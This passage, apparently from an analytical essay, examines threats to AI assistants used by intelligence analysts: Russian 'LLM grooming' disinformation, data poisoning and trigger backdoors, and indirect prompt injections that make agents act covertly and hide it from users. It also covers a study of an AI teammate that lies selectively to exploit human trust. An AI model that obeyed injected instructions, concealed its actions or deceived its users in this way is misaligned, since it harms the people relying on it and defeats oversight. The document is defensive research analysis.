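The main case is the Pravda network, which has no connection with the newspaper of that name. It consists of about 150 websites, of which about 40 are in Russian and have domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network put out 3.6 million articles in a year. It only copies material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* (2025) counts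 at least 207 provably false claims among its narratives. CEPA's *How to Make AI Tell the Truth* gives a newer figure of more than six million articles in a year for a Russian disinformation network. If this is the same network, its output has grown by two thirds.

Few people seem to read the network's sites. One of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to traffic data cited by The Decoder. The American Sunlight Project, a disinformation research group, concluded in February 2025 that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots, and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLMs, or large language models, are the models behind chatbots). In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the group writes of a "potential intent".

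That caution is sensible, because the group infers the intent from the pattern of publication, and millions of articles that hardly anyone reads could have at least one other explanation. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and a huge article count would help with that too.

### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published the audit that made the network famous. The audit, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, on 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5% of answers, identified it as disinformation in 48.2% and gave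 no clear answer in 18.2%, according to the breakdown in The Decoder.

On April 22, 2025, about seven weeks after that report, Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test. They put 13 English prompts to four chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2) from Manchester and Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city, and got 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Another 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site, but just four answers used such a link to support a falsehood.

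They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its coding rules, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false. The last criticism is hard to reconcile with the breakdown above, which has a separate category for flagged claims. But without the coding rules, nobody outside NewsGuard can check how it sorted the answers.

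The two tests also differed in what they asked. The 13 prompts were of three types, and each prompt produced 32 answers.

| Type of prompt | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five taken from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 | 9% |
| Five about very specific claims in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 | 13% |
| Three about broad claims that major media had debunked | 96 | 0 | 0% |

Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. A chatbot that searches for a supposed biological laboratory in Armenia finds little except the Pravda story, so it cites that. When reputable coverage exists, the chatbot uses it, however many copies of the false story are online. If volume alone could steer chatbots, they should also have linked to Pravda for the broad claims. This is a fair argument against CEPA's view that models treat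 frequency as credibility, at least for material that a chatbot retrieves.

It is weaker as an argument against deliberate manipulation. An attacker can create a void by inventing a story so specific that nobody else has written about it, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting such voids on purpose. Lawfare attributes some chatbot errors to false stories that had already spread widely through fringe outlets, and others to direct attempts to corrupt the systems.

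Neither audit examined a model's training data. A link shows that a chatbot retrieved a page, but a model that learned a false claim in training could repeat it without a link. At least 17 of the 21 false answers in the second audit did not rely on a Pravda link, and the audit's results can't show where those claims came from. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would help distinguish claims learned in training from claims retrieved from the web.

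The averages are low, but the products differed widely. Gemini supported the false claim in 13.5% of its answers, accounting for 14 of the 21 answers that did so. Nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot, so it must have linked to the network in about a third of its 104 answers. Analysts whose agency gives them only one assistant face that assistant's error rate rather than the average.

Of the 30 chatbot answers that cited Pravda without endorsing the claim, only one explicitly named the site as a source of disinformation. About a third presented the claim as one side of "conflicting reports". Analysts expect real sources to conflict, so they could easily mistake a planted story for part of an honest disagreement.

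Alyukov and colleagues conclude that ordinary users are unlikely to encounter such material, because a user would have to ask a highly specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards would then have to fail. But analysts routinely ask such questions. A question like "Has the 9th Brigade unloaded vehicles at this station?" is much closer to the laboratory prompts than to a question about the causes of the war. The rate on narrow prompts is therefore the better guide for analysts, though it rests on only ten questions.

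Later evidence adds little. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal retest in which no Pravda links appeared. In it, ChatGPT and Copilot labelled as false two of the claims NewsGuard had tested, including the claim that Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) had already recorded no Pravda links for a question about that claim in April (appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*). There seems to be no comparable published test of the chatbots people use in 2026. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) claims that adversaries are poisoning the models that defence analysts rely on, but says it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered the problem in its own systems.

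An agency can easily block the 150 known domains without first settling the question of intent, but this won't block copies of their stories on other sites. Alyukov and colleagues would rather have search engines warn users about data voids and news organisations fill them. That could work for a rumour about a laboratory, but no newspaper will publish reliable daily reports on a foreign brigade's garrison.

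### Data as a military target

Some defence writers now treat this as a problem of war as much as of propaganda. Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that armed forces will attack the data behind an opponent's AI systems, just as they attack bases and ships. More data makes such a system more useful but also more vulnerable, particularly when it mixes secret reporting with commercial and public sources.

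*The Data Is the Target*, a reprint in Homeland Security News Wire, describes how the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system had access to both intercepted signals and open-source data. Bresnick and Probasco use the case to illustrate the risk of combining sources and do not present it as a proven attack. But unlike the chatbot audits, it involves working analysts and a decision that could have started a crisis.

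Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, says in Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* that simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. He says this makes it harder for the United States to unite its response to an attack. A counterintelligence official expects every source to become more suspect. Another official describes a shared picture for operators that draws on dozens, if not thousands, of data sources and updates every 15 minutes, which leaves little time to question any one source.

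Bradley says the government is working to protect its data sets from attacks by AI agents. Neither this work nor the White House memorandum's rules against tampering covers material that was false from the start. As O'Brien points out, data has integrity if it hasn't been altered, even if it is false.

Mulligan (2026) argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that the rational response to deepfakes and AI errors is to treat digital messages as "lower-trust by default". Mulligan is a former CIA case officer now at the research organisation RAND, and the article, published in the CIA's journal, gives his own view. In one of his hypothetical cases, an adversary hides its important phone calls by generating ten fake ones for each real one. An analyst who picks an intercepted call at random then has a 1 in 11 chance, about 9%, of hearing a real one. A human source inside the organisation might know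 which calls took place, even without knowing what anyone said, and the analyst could then use the intercepts to learn what was said in those calls.

He also considers a message with two parts, one that depends on the truth and one that only makes the message convincing. If AI tailors the second part to the reader, he argues, she can no longer treat feeling convinced as evidence, so she should change her mind less.

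Human sources lie too, and Mulligan concedes that AI will help them. A source could give a model the names, structures and past reports of his organisation and have it invent plausible secrets to sell. Mulligan replies that a properly executed dead drop, in which a source leaves material at a hidden spot, at least assures the officer that the material comes from her source, whereas a phone call may come from a machine. This establishes who sent the material, but not whether it is true. His remedy is also limited because few sources can vouch for a whole ministry's calls, and they can seldom do so within the hour.

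### An alarm with people at two of its steps

A different response is to look for the campaign behind the posts instead of judging each post alone. Kosack and Krüger, in *Human-AI Collaboration in Cognitive Warfare*, propose a Disinformation Monitoring and Alert System for NATO. Both work at the German Aerospace Center. Their design has four main steps:

1. Web crawlers and detectors of fake news and deepfakes flag suspicious articles, images and posts about chosen subjects, such as an election.
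2. Software collects background on the flagged items, including who posted or shared them, when and from where.
3. A pattern-recognition system checks whether the items fit a preset pattern of a campaign. New accounts that push one topic just before a vote, with links to a hostile government, might fit.
4. A decision follows on whether this is a campaign. If it is, the system sends an alert to political or military staff, who choose what to do.

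The first two steps run without people, because no team could read that much in time. In the third step, people can direct the system to regions or subjects it has neglected, and in the fourth, they alone make the decision. This arrangement is a human-AI team with a human in the loop.

Kosack and Krüger put people there mainly for security. An attacker who works out the pattern can run decoy campaigns only to set off the alarm. Decoys take less work than real campaigns because they don't have to persuade anyone, and enough of them would cause alert fatigue. The operator has to notice that a decoy lacks the careful detail of a campaign meant to convince people.

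This distinction may not last, because Kosack and Krüger themselves expect generative AI to make decoys easier to produce, and the same tools can supply the detail an operator would look for. The detectors at the first step are another weakness. If they miss an item, the operator at the fourth step never sees it, and if they flag genuine posts about a real troop movement, an alert could discredit true reports.

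Operators also need long experience in international relations, daily briefings, a good knowledge of the system's weaknesses and enough time. Kosack and Krüger warn that a hurried operator may approve the machine's result without checking it, and that automation bias could cancel the protection she is there to provide, especially against decoys.

Nobody has reported a test of the system, which Kosack and Krüger call "still a theoretical concept", so there are no figures for how many campaigns it would find, how many false alarms it would raise or how well operators would recognise decoys. Researchers could run a first trial without live data by mixing archived posts from a known campaign with ordinary posts and generated decoys, then comparing the operators' decisions with those of the software alone.

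## Planting material that changes what the assistant says

An alarm designed to detect whole campaigns can miss a single planted article. The article may still reach the analyst through her AI assistant, as one sentence and a link in a summary.

Suppose the foreign army sets up a fake local newspaper, which reports that the 9th Brigade's missing vehicles have gone to a repair plant far from the border. The analyst asks her assistant where the vehicles are. The article passes through five steps before it reaches her screen.

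| Step | What the software does | What the analyst can see | What she can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Copies the article's text from the web | At most, a list of sites | Who runs the site, and any text that a browser hides |
| Indexing | Cuts the text into passages and stores each as a list of numbers that represents its meaning | Nothing | What a passage has lost, such as the date above it |
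| Retrieval | Picks the few passages closest to the question | Sometimes, the passages it picked | True passages that ranked just below them |
| Summary | Gives the question and the passages to the model, which writes an answer | The answer | How much each passage shaped the wording |
| Citation | Attaches links | A headline and the name of a site | Whether the claim is true |

The assistant's answer depends heavily on which passages it retrieves. If it retrieves five and three come from the fake newspaper, only two can come from other sources about the brigade.

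Some systems show analysts more than others. *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the NSA's technical journal *The Next Wave*, describes a prototype retrieval system that four research institutions built to give intelligence analysts the transparency they need. Such a system can fill in more of the third column, but it can't identify who planted an article.

### Three mechanisms and the access each one needs

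The simplest planted article contains a false claim, which the assistant repeats faithfully. The attacker only needs to publish somewhere that the assistant searches.

In an indirect prompt injection, the article also contains instructions to the assistant. NIST, the US standards institute, also calls this agent hijacking. The attacker again needs only to place text where the assistant will read it, such as a web page, an email or a shared file. But the attack fails if the assistant reads the instructions without following them.

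Data poisoning targets the assistant's store of documents or the model itself. If the store draws on the open web, an attacker only has to publish material there. An agency's internal collection is harder to reach, and the attacker would need an insider or control of a feed that supplies it. To poison the model, the attacker has to place the material before the developer gathers the training data.

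All three lower the AI accuracy *a*, but they leave different traces, which matters when the analyst tries to check an answer.

### Poisoning the collection or the model

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the planting of documents as an attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved passages. The search software must rank a planted text close to the question, and the model must then give the attacker's answer. With five planted texts per question in a collection of millions, the attack produced the chosen wrong answer about 90% of the time. The attacker has to know the questions in advance, but an army can easily guess what foreign analysts will ask about its brigades.

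Poisoning a model during training used to look much harder because earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger. In this case, the model wrote gibberish after a trigger phrase and behaved normally otherwise.

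The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. It did not work with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. A second backdoor, which switched the output from English to German, also depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. The same was true of a backdoor added during fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train a model on selected examples.

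These results fall short of showing that an attacker could plant a belief about the 9th Brigade in an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the German backdoor. Their models were also small by current standards, and any analyst would notice if an assistant produced gibberish.

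Unlike a trigger phrase that appears nowhere else, a false claim about a brigade also has to compete with true reports that contradict it. Mammen, Kline and Wall, of the NSA's AI Security Center, write in The Next Wave that plentiful accurate information dampens the effect of stray errors in training data. That should protect the basic facts of a war better than the state of one garrison, which hardly anyone writes about. Publishing enough articles is not an obstacle, since the Pravda network publishes 3.6 million a year, or 250 every 37 minutes. However, nobody has shown publicly that a few hundred articles can plant a specific, believable falsehood in a finished assistant.

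*AI Forge*, a research plan from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, says that guaranteeing the integrity of internet-scale training data is "likely intractable". It asks researchers for ways to limit the influence of suspect data, and for tests that reveal a backdoor even when nobody can find the documents that planted it. There seems to be no published figure for how well current commercial models resist this kind of poisoning.

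### Instructions hidden in a source

Hidden instructions are much easier to test, because a researcher can plant one and see within seconds whether the model follows it. Greshake and colleagues (2023) named this attack indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat. It can work because a language model receives the user's question and the retrieved passages as one stretch of text, and only its training helps it distinguish a request from something it should merely read.

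The largest published test that also covers concealment is a contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and several AI developers. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the results. An attack normally counted only if the model carried out a harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

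In one scenario that comes close to an analyst's work, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Instructions in a fake marketing email make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise ordinary summary.

464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attempt still succeeded against Opus 4.5 in each of 13 of the 37 scenarios. The most vulnerable setting was agents that call tools, where 4.8% of attempts succeeded. This setting is the most like an assistant that searches documents.

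Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those cases its answer met the conditions for staying hidden. Opus 4.5's answer met those conditions in about a quarter of the cases where it took the harmful action. Many agents log their steps, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

Contestants could read the whole conversation before they wrote their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas an army rarely knows an analyst's exact question or which tools her assistant has. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one turn. But most of the scenarios required an action such as leaking data or changing code. Making an assistant leave reports of military trains out of a summary requires no unusual action, and the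 published rates don't show whether that makes the attack easier.

### How well the models of late 2026 resist

Gray Swan repeated the contest through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and the attacks it collects are used in a standard test. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, describes a version with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. On that test, 0.2% of single attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, as did 2.0% of attackers who had 15 attempts. The figures for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. These figures come from Anthropic's system card, the testing report that a developer publishes with a model.

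Gray Swan now also publishes results itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Anthropic's models did almost as well as Gemini. An agency with a closed network may have good reasons to prefer an open-weight model like Nemotron, which anyone can download and run, but it would then have to supply much of the protection itself.

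By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol is about 75 times as likely to fail when an attack comes through outside content as when it comes through the chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the failure rates as 3.77% and about 0.05%. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports a robustness score of 97.13% against indirect attacks, those that come through outside content, which implies a failure rate of 2.87%.

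The same model can also look safe or unsafe depending on the test. The fixed set of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 0.5% of single attempts. VentureBeat reports that Gray Swan's automated attacker, which adapts to the model, had a success rate of 7.03% in a coding environment, which extra safeguards reduced to 2.09%. In a browser, Anthropic measured a rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. It also cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

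*ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026), from the AI security vendor Alice, reports worse results. It tested eight leading models in 147 workplace scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. Alice has a commercial interest in such findings, and a failure in its test may not mean the same as a failure in Gray Swan's. An agency learns more by attacking its own set-up than by comparing published averages, because an analyst's assistant works with a particular set of documents and tools.

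Known incidents of prompt injection remain few, but Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that OWASP, a software security organisation, still ranks it as the greatest threat to applications built on language models. Cross describes EchoLeak, a prompt injection vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an attacker could extract data without any action by the user.

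### What a low rate means over many attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent. All *n* of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At 0.5% per attempt, 10 attempts give the attacker a 5% chance, 100 give him 39%, and 1,000 give him 99%.

Real attempts are not independent. The table compares the formula with measured rates for four Claude models. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat and were measured while the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards.

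| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rates rise more slowly, probably because some set-ups have a weakness that a persistent attacker soon finds, while others resist nearly everything. The Opus 4.5 figures fit well with a simple mix in which 7.5% of attempts succeed in 63% of set-ups and none succeed in the rest. This gives an overall success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Other mixes might fit too, but if this one is roughly right, an attacker who has failed a hundred times is almost certainly facing a set-up he can't break, and a defender gains more from finding the weak set-ups than from lowering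 the average success rate.

The testers could also see each reply and adjust the next attempt. The foreign army never sees the analyst's screen, but it can test its attacks on a commercial model first, and it doesn't need to know which model she uses. Dziemian and colleagues reran the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 in the contest, and the attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

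Each failed attempt that an attacker publishes leaves a page with suspicious text on it, so repeated attempts raise the risk of exposure. By the same formula, if each page has a 1% chance of being noticed, a hundred pages give a 63% chance that at least one exposes the operation. The attacker can avoid this risk by rehearsing in private.

### Defences around the model

Developers harden a model by attacking it, collecting the attacks that work and training it to resist them, but training on more attacks does not always make it more resistant. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH trained two copies of the same small model, one on 7,132 working attacks found by one tool and the other on 4,282 found by another. Attackers then hijacked the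 first copy in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks and the second in up to 11. The researchers suspect that the larger set consisted mostly of a few tricks in different words.

One training method rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the model to check, before each action, whether that action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks against the three models tested this way.

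Filters that throw out suspicious documents can also throw out information an analyst needs. Help Net Security reports that with one such filter, PromptGuard, an agent under attack finished only 16.19% of its users' real tasks, because the filter also removed data the agent needed. An attacker could exploit this by adding a suspicious line to a page that carries a true report about the brigade, for example in a comment below it. The filter may then remove the report.

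Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do. For example, one model without tools could read each article and return only a unit, a place and a date. A second model, which never sees the article, would draft the answer from those three fields. A hidden instruction could then do very little, but the repair plant from the fake newspaper would still appear in the "place" field.

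### What a link to a source proves

The usual reply to these risks is that the analyst can check the sources. Mammen, Kline and Wall note in The Next Wave that models connected to search engines now generally return links, so users can "dig deeper and corroborate the information".

Links to sources help an analyst only if she opens them, and there seems to be no published measurement of how often intelligence analysts do. If she asks 40 questions a day and each answer has five links, checking every link for two minutes would take her almost seven hours.

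When she does open a link, she mostly checks whether the page supports the sentence. This is a good test for claims the assistant has invented or misread. The fake newspaper passes it because the page does report that the vehicles went to the repair plant. The citation correctly identifies the source of the claim but doesn't establish that the claim is true.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the analyst opens the links for 30% of answers and, once she looks, recognises 90% of the assistant's own inventions but only 20% of planted pages. Her catch rate *c* is then 27% for the assistant's inventions and 6% for planted pages. Opening every link would raise these rates to 90% and 20%, so she would still miss four out of five planted claims.

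An analyst who opens the assistant's links may still miss a hidden instruction. The page containing it may look harmless in her browser, and if the instruction made the assistant leave out a report, there will be no link to that report. She would have to search for it separately, and she has no particular reason to. Links are more useful against a poisoned model, because the assistant may state the false claim without a source or cite a page that does not support it, and she can notice either.

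To detect a planted page, she has to check where the claim came from as well as its wording. A newspaper that first appeared online last month deserves less weight than one with a ten-year archive. Software could show her the age of each site and group passages with the same text, so that she counts copies as one source. A new satellite photograph is again the better test, since several dozen armoured vehicles should be visible in the repair plant's yard.

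## An AI teammate that lies: an experiment with 25 teams

Hidden instructions and poisoned data can make an assistant give a harmful answer, but the attack works only if the analyst believes it. She is more likely to believe an assistant that has been right for weeks than one she started using yesterday. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an assistant earns a team's trust and then exploits it. The study gave each of 25 three-person teams an AI assistant and had them play 25 rounds of trivia. The assistant helped for ten rounds. The players did not know that it could lie in the other 15.

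The US Army Research Office funded the work, but the players answered quiz questions and did no intelligence analysis. *Learning to Lie* came out as a preprint in March 2025, and a revised version appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

### How the game turned trust into points

Each round had four steps:

1. The team discussed how hard a question to take, with more points on offer for harder ones.
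2. Each player answered alone.
3. The players saw the AI's answer and talked. Each then divided a fixed number of points among the three players and the AI, according to whom they believed.
4. The game revealed the right answer and the team's score.

Only points given to someone with the right answer counted. In matrix notation,

Score = 1ᵀAp

Here *A* is the influence matrix, with a row for each player who gives points and a column for each team member who receives them. The list *p* has a 1 for each member who is right and a 0 for each who is wrong. Multiplying *A* by *p* gives each player's useful points, and 1ᵀ adds up the three results. This invented example gives each player 100 points and leaves out the extra reward for hard questions.

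| Points given by | To player 1 | To player 2 | To player 3 | To the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Player 2 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Player 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 70 | 40 | 110 |

If only player 1 and the AI are right, *p* is (1, 0, 0, 1) and the team scores 80 + 110 = 190 out of 300. If the AI gives a wrong answer and nobody moves any points, the score is 80. But the players see the AI's answer before they divide their points, so a lie can also change the matrix. If the AI gives the same wrong answer as player 2, and players 2 and 3 each move 10 points from player 1 to player 2, the score falls to 60.

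Musaffar's team reproduces a chat log from an early round that shows this kind of influence. Two of the three players had chosen Berkshire, while the third player and the AI had chosen Hertfordshire. One of the Berkshire players then switched "only because AI" had picked Hertfordshire, and the group leaned towards Hertfordshire too.

The points measure trust only roughly, because players who spread them are partly playing safe. A player who thinks the AI's answer has a 60% chance of being right and her own a 30% chance can expect 60 points if she gives all her points to the AI's answer, but 45 if she splits them evenly between the two.

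### How the assistant decided when to lie

For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. After that, it chose each round whether to tell the truth or lie. When it lied, it agreed with the player with the best record so far, provided that player was wrong in that round, so the false answer already had a credible human supporter.

The assistant used model-based reinforcement learning to decide whether to lie. In this method, software learns to predict how its surroundings will respond to different actions, then chooses an action by comparing the predicted results. The assistant predicted how the players would divide their points after a lie and after a true answer, in the current round and in later ones.

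Musaffar and colleagues built two versions of the attacker, each with its own way of predicting trust. One used a formula based on a 2021 model by Guo and Yang of how a single person's trust in a machine changes. In the preprint, a player's trust *t* is a random draw between 0 and 1:

t ~ Beta(1 + w_s n_s, 1 + w_f n_f)

The Beta distribution describes how likely each value between 0 and 1 is. *n_s* is the number of right answers so far, and *n_f* is the number of wrong ones. The weights *w_s* and *w_f* measure how strongly the player reacts to right and wrong answers, respectively. Average trust is the first term in the brackets divided by the sum of both terms.

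Suppose a player reacts twice as strongly to a wrong answer as to a right one, so *w_s* is 1 and *w_f* is 2. After 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones, her average trust is 9 / (9 + 5), or 0.64. Three more wrong answers lower it to 9 / (9 + 11), or 0.45. Her trust would then return to 0.64 only after 11 right answers in a row.

An unsigned summary, Papernotes' *Learning to Lie* (2026), says the revised version replaces the random draw with a fixed value. Trust still depends on the record of right and wrong answers, and a separate setting controls how sensitive a player is to failures.

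The other attacker used a small neural network trained on earlier games. It predicted all twelve numbers in the influence matrix from the members' recent results, mainly those of the last five rounds. Its predictions were better than the formula's, even for teams left out of its training data. In the preprint, the formula predicted the matrix less accurately than assuming that everyone gets equal points. The revised formula beats that assumption and, according to the conference abstract of *Learning to Lie*, "does not lag too far behind" the network. Both versions of the paper report the same division of teams and the same significance levels for the attacks, so the revision seems to have improved the description of the players without changing the attack they faced.

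### Why a selective liar can do more harm

If an assistant always lies, many of its lies achieve little. When all three players know the capital of France, a false answer makes them trust the assistant less and hardly affects the score. The assistant does better to tell the truth there and lie only on questions the players are unsure about.

The trust formula shows how much difference this can make. Suppose the player with an average trust of 0.64 faces 15 more questions. She is unsure about every third question and knows the answers to the rest. One assistant lies every time, while the other lies only when she is unsure.

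| Question she is unsure about | Trust in the constant liar | Trust in the selective liar |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 6th | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 9th | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 12th | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 15th | 0.21 | 0.59 |

The selective liar tells a third as many lies as the other liar, and she trusts it almost twice as much on average (0.63 against 0.33) on the five questions where a lie can do damage.

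This advantage depends on some questions being better targets than others. If the analyst were unsure about all 15, the constant liar would do nearly as well as any planner. The best schedule in this model would then be to tell the truth twice and lie 13 times, but that would raise her total trust in false answers by only about 3% over constant lying, because her trust falls too slowly in the formula for waiting alone to help much. So an attacker gains most from knowing which questions the analyst can't judge for herself, which gives the foreign army another reason to want a record of her searches.

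The hostile assistant also seems to have told the truth often. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026), which used the same records to test whether a language model could recognise the hostile assistant, describes the 625 single rounds as heavily weighted towards benign behaviour. The hostile phase supplied 375 of those rounds, so many of the 375 must have been harmless.

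However, no team played against an assistant that always lied, so the experiment didn't measure how much the planning added. The evidence that planning helps comes from models like the one above.

### What the teams lost

The researchers compared each group's scores in the last 15 rounds with the scores predicted from its first 10. The percentages below come from Papernotes, and the *p*-values come from the study. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the attack had no effect. The intervals are rough estimates from the *p*-values, assuming a two-sided test and a normal distribution.

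| Attacker's trust model | Teams | Change in score | p-value | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 12 | −15% | 0.12 | −34% to +4% |
| Neural network | 13 | −24% | below 0.01 | −42% to −6%, or narrower |

The network's attack clearly harmed the teams, but how much is uncertain. The formula's attack may have harmed them too, but a result this weak could easily be due to chance. Twelve teams are too few to support the abstract's claim that both attacks "can effectively harm the human team."

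Every team faced an attack, so there was no comparison group with an honest assistant for all 25 rounds. Tiredness or harder questions might explain part of the loss, though a breakdown of 375 rounds in the preprint makes that less likely. Hard questions made up 47% of the total before the attack and 49% during it. Average trivia accuracy, apparently that of the human players, rose from about 42% before the attack to 45% during it.

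Those accuracies also mean that the assistant was by far the best member of the team while it was honest, so some of the loss must come from losing its help. Suppose a team gives 30% of its points to an AI that is right 75% of the time, and the rest to people who are right 42% of the time. It gets about 52% of the available points. If the AI turns hostile and the team ignores it from the next question on, the team gets 42%, a relative loss of 19%, even though nobody has believed a lie. The 24% loss therefore doesn't measure deception alone, because an attacker could do much of this damage just by taking away a good assistant.

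The network's attack also lowered scores more than the formula's (*p* below 0.05), but this doesn't prove that better predictions of trust caused the difference. The two attacks were used on different teams. According to Papernotes, the formula's attack was also meant to make the team do worse than it would have without an AI, while the network's was meant simply to minimise the predicted score. One attack planned to the end of the game, and the other planned five rounds ahead.

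### Distrust that came too late

The players noticed that something was wrong. Under the network's attack, they gave fewer and fewer points to whichever answer the AI had chosen, a statistically significant decline (*p* < 0.001). Under the formula's attack, the decline was weak. According to Papernotes, trust in the AI had risen during the honest phase, while trust in the best human player had fallen.

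Musaffar and colleagues conclude that the distrust came only after the attack had done significant harm. They also found that players gave the AI more points on harder questions, where they were least able to catch a lie. This is an example of a wider tendency to rely too much on machines.

Teams learned much less about their own members. They didn't come to trust their best player more or their worst player less. Perhaps the players were too similar for 25 rounds to show who was better, or perhaps people are slow to revise their opinions of others. Another possible explanation, from Musaffar's team, is that the AI weakened the best player's influence by siding with that player when it lied. In an intelligence unit, a hostile assistant might do the same to the most experienced analyst by repeatedly backing her mistakes, so that her colleagues start to trust her less as well as the assistant.

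In this experiment, the AI accuracy *a*, the wrongful override rate *u* and the catch rate *c* all change, whereas the simple formula for a team's accuracy treats them as constants. The attacker lowers *a* by lying, and both *c* and *u* rise as the players become suspicious. The catch rate was lowest just when the lies began, which an average over 25 rounds does not show.

### Language models in the players' place

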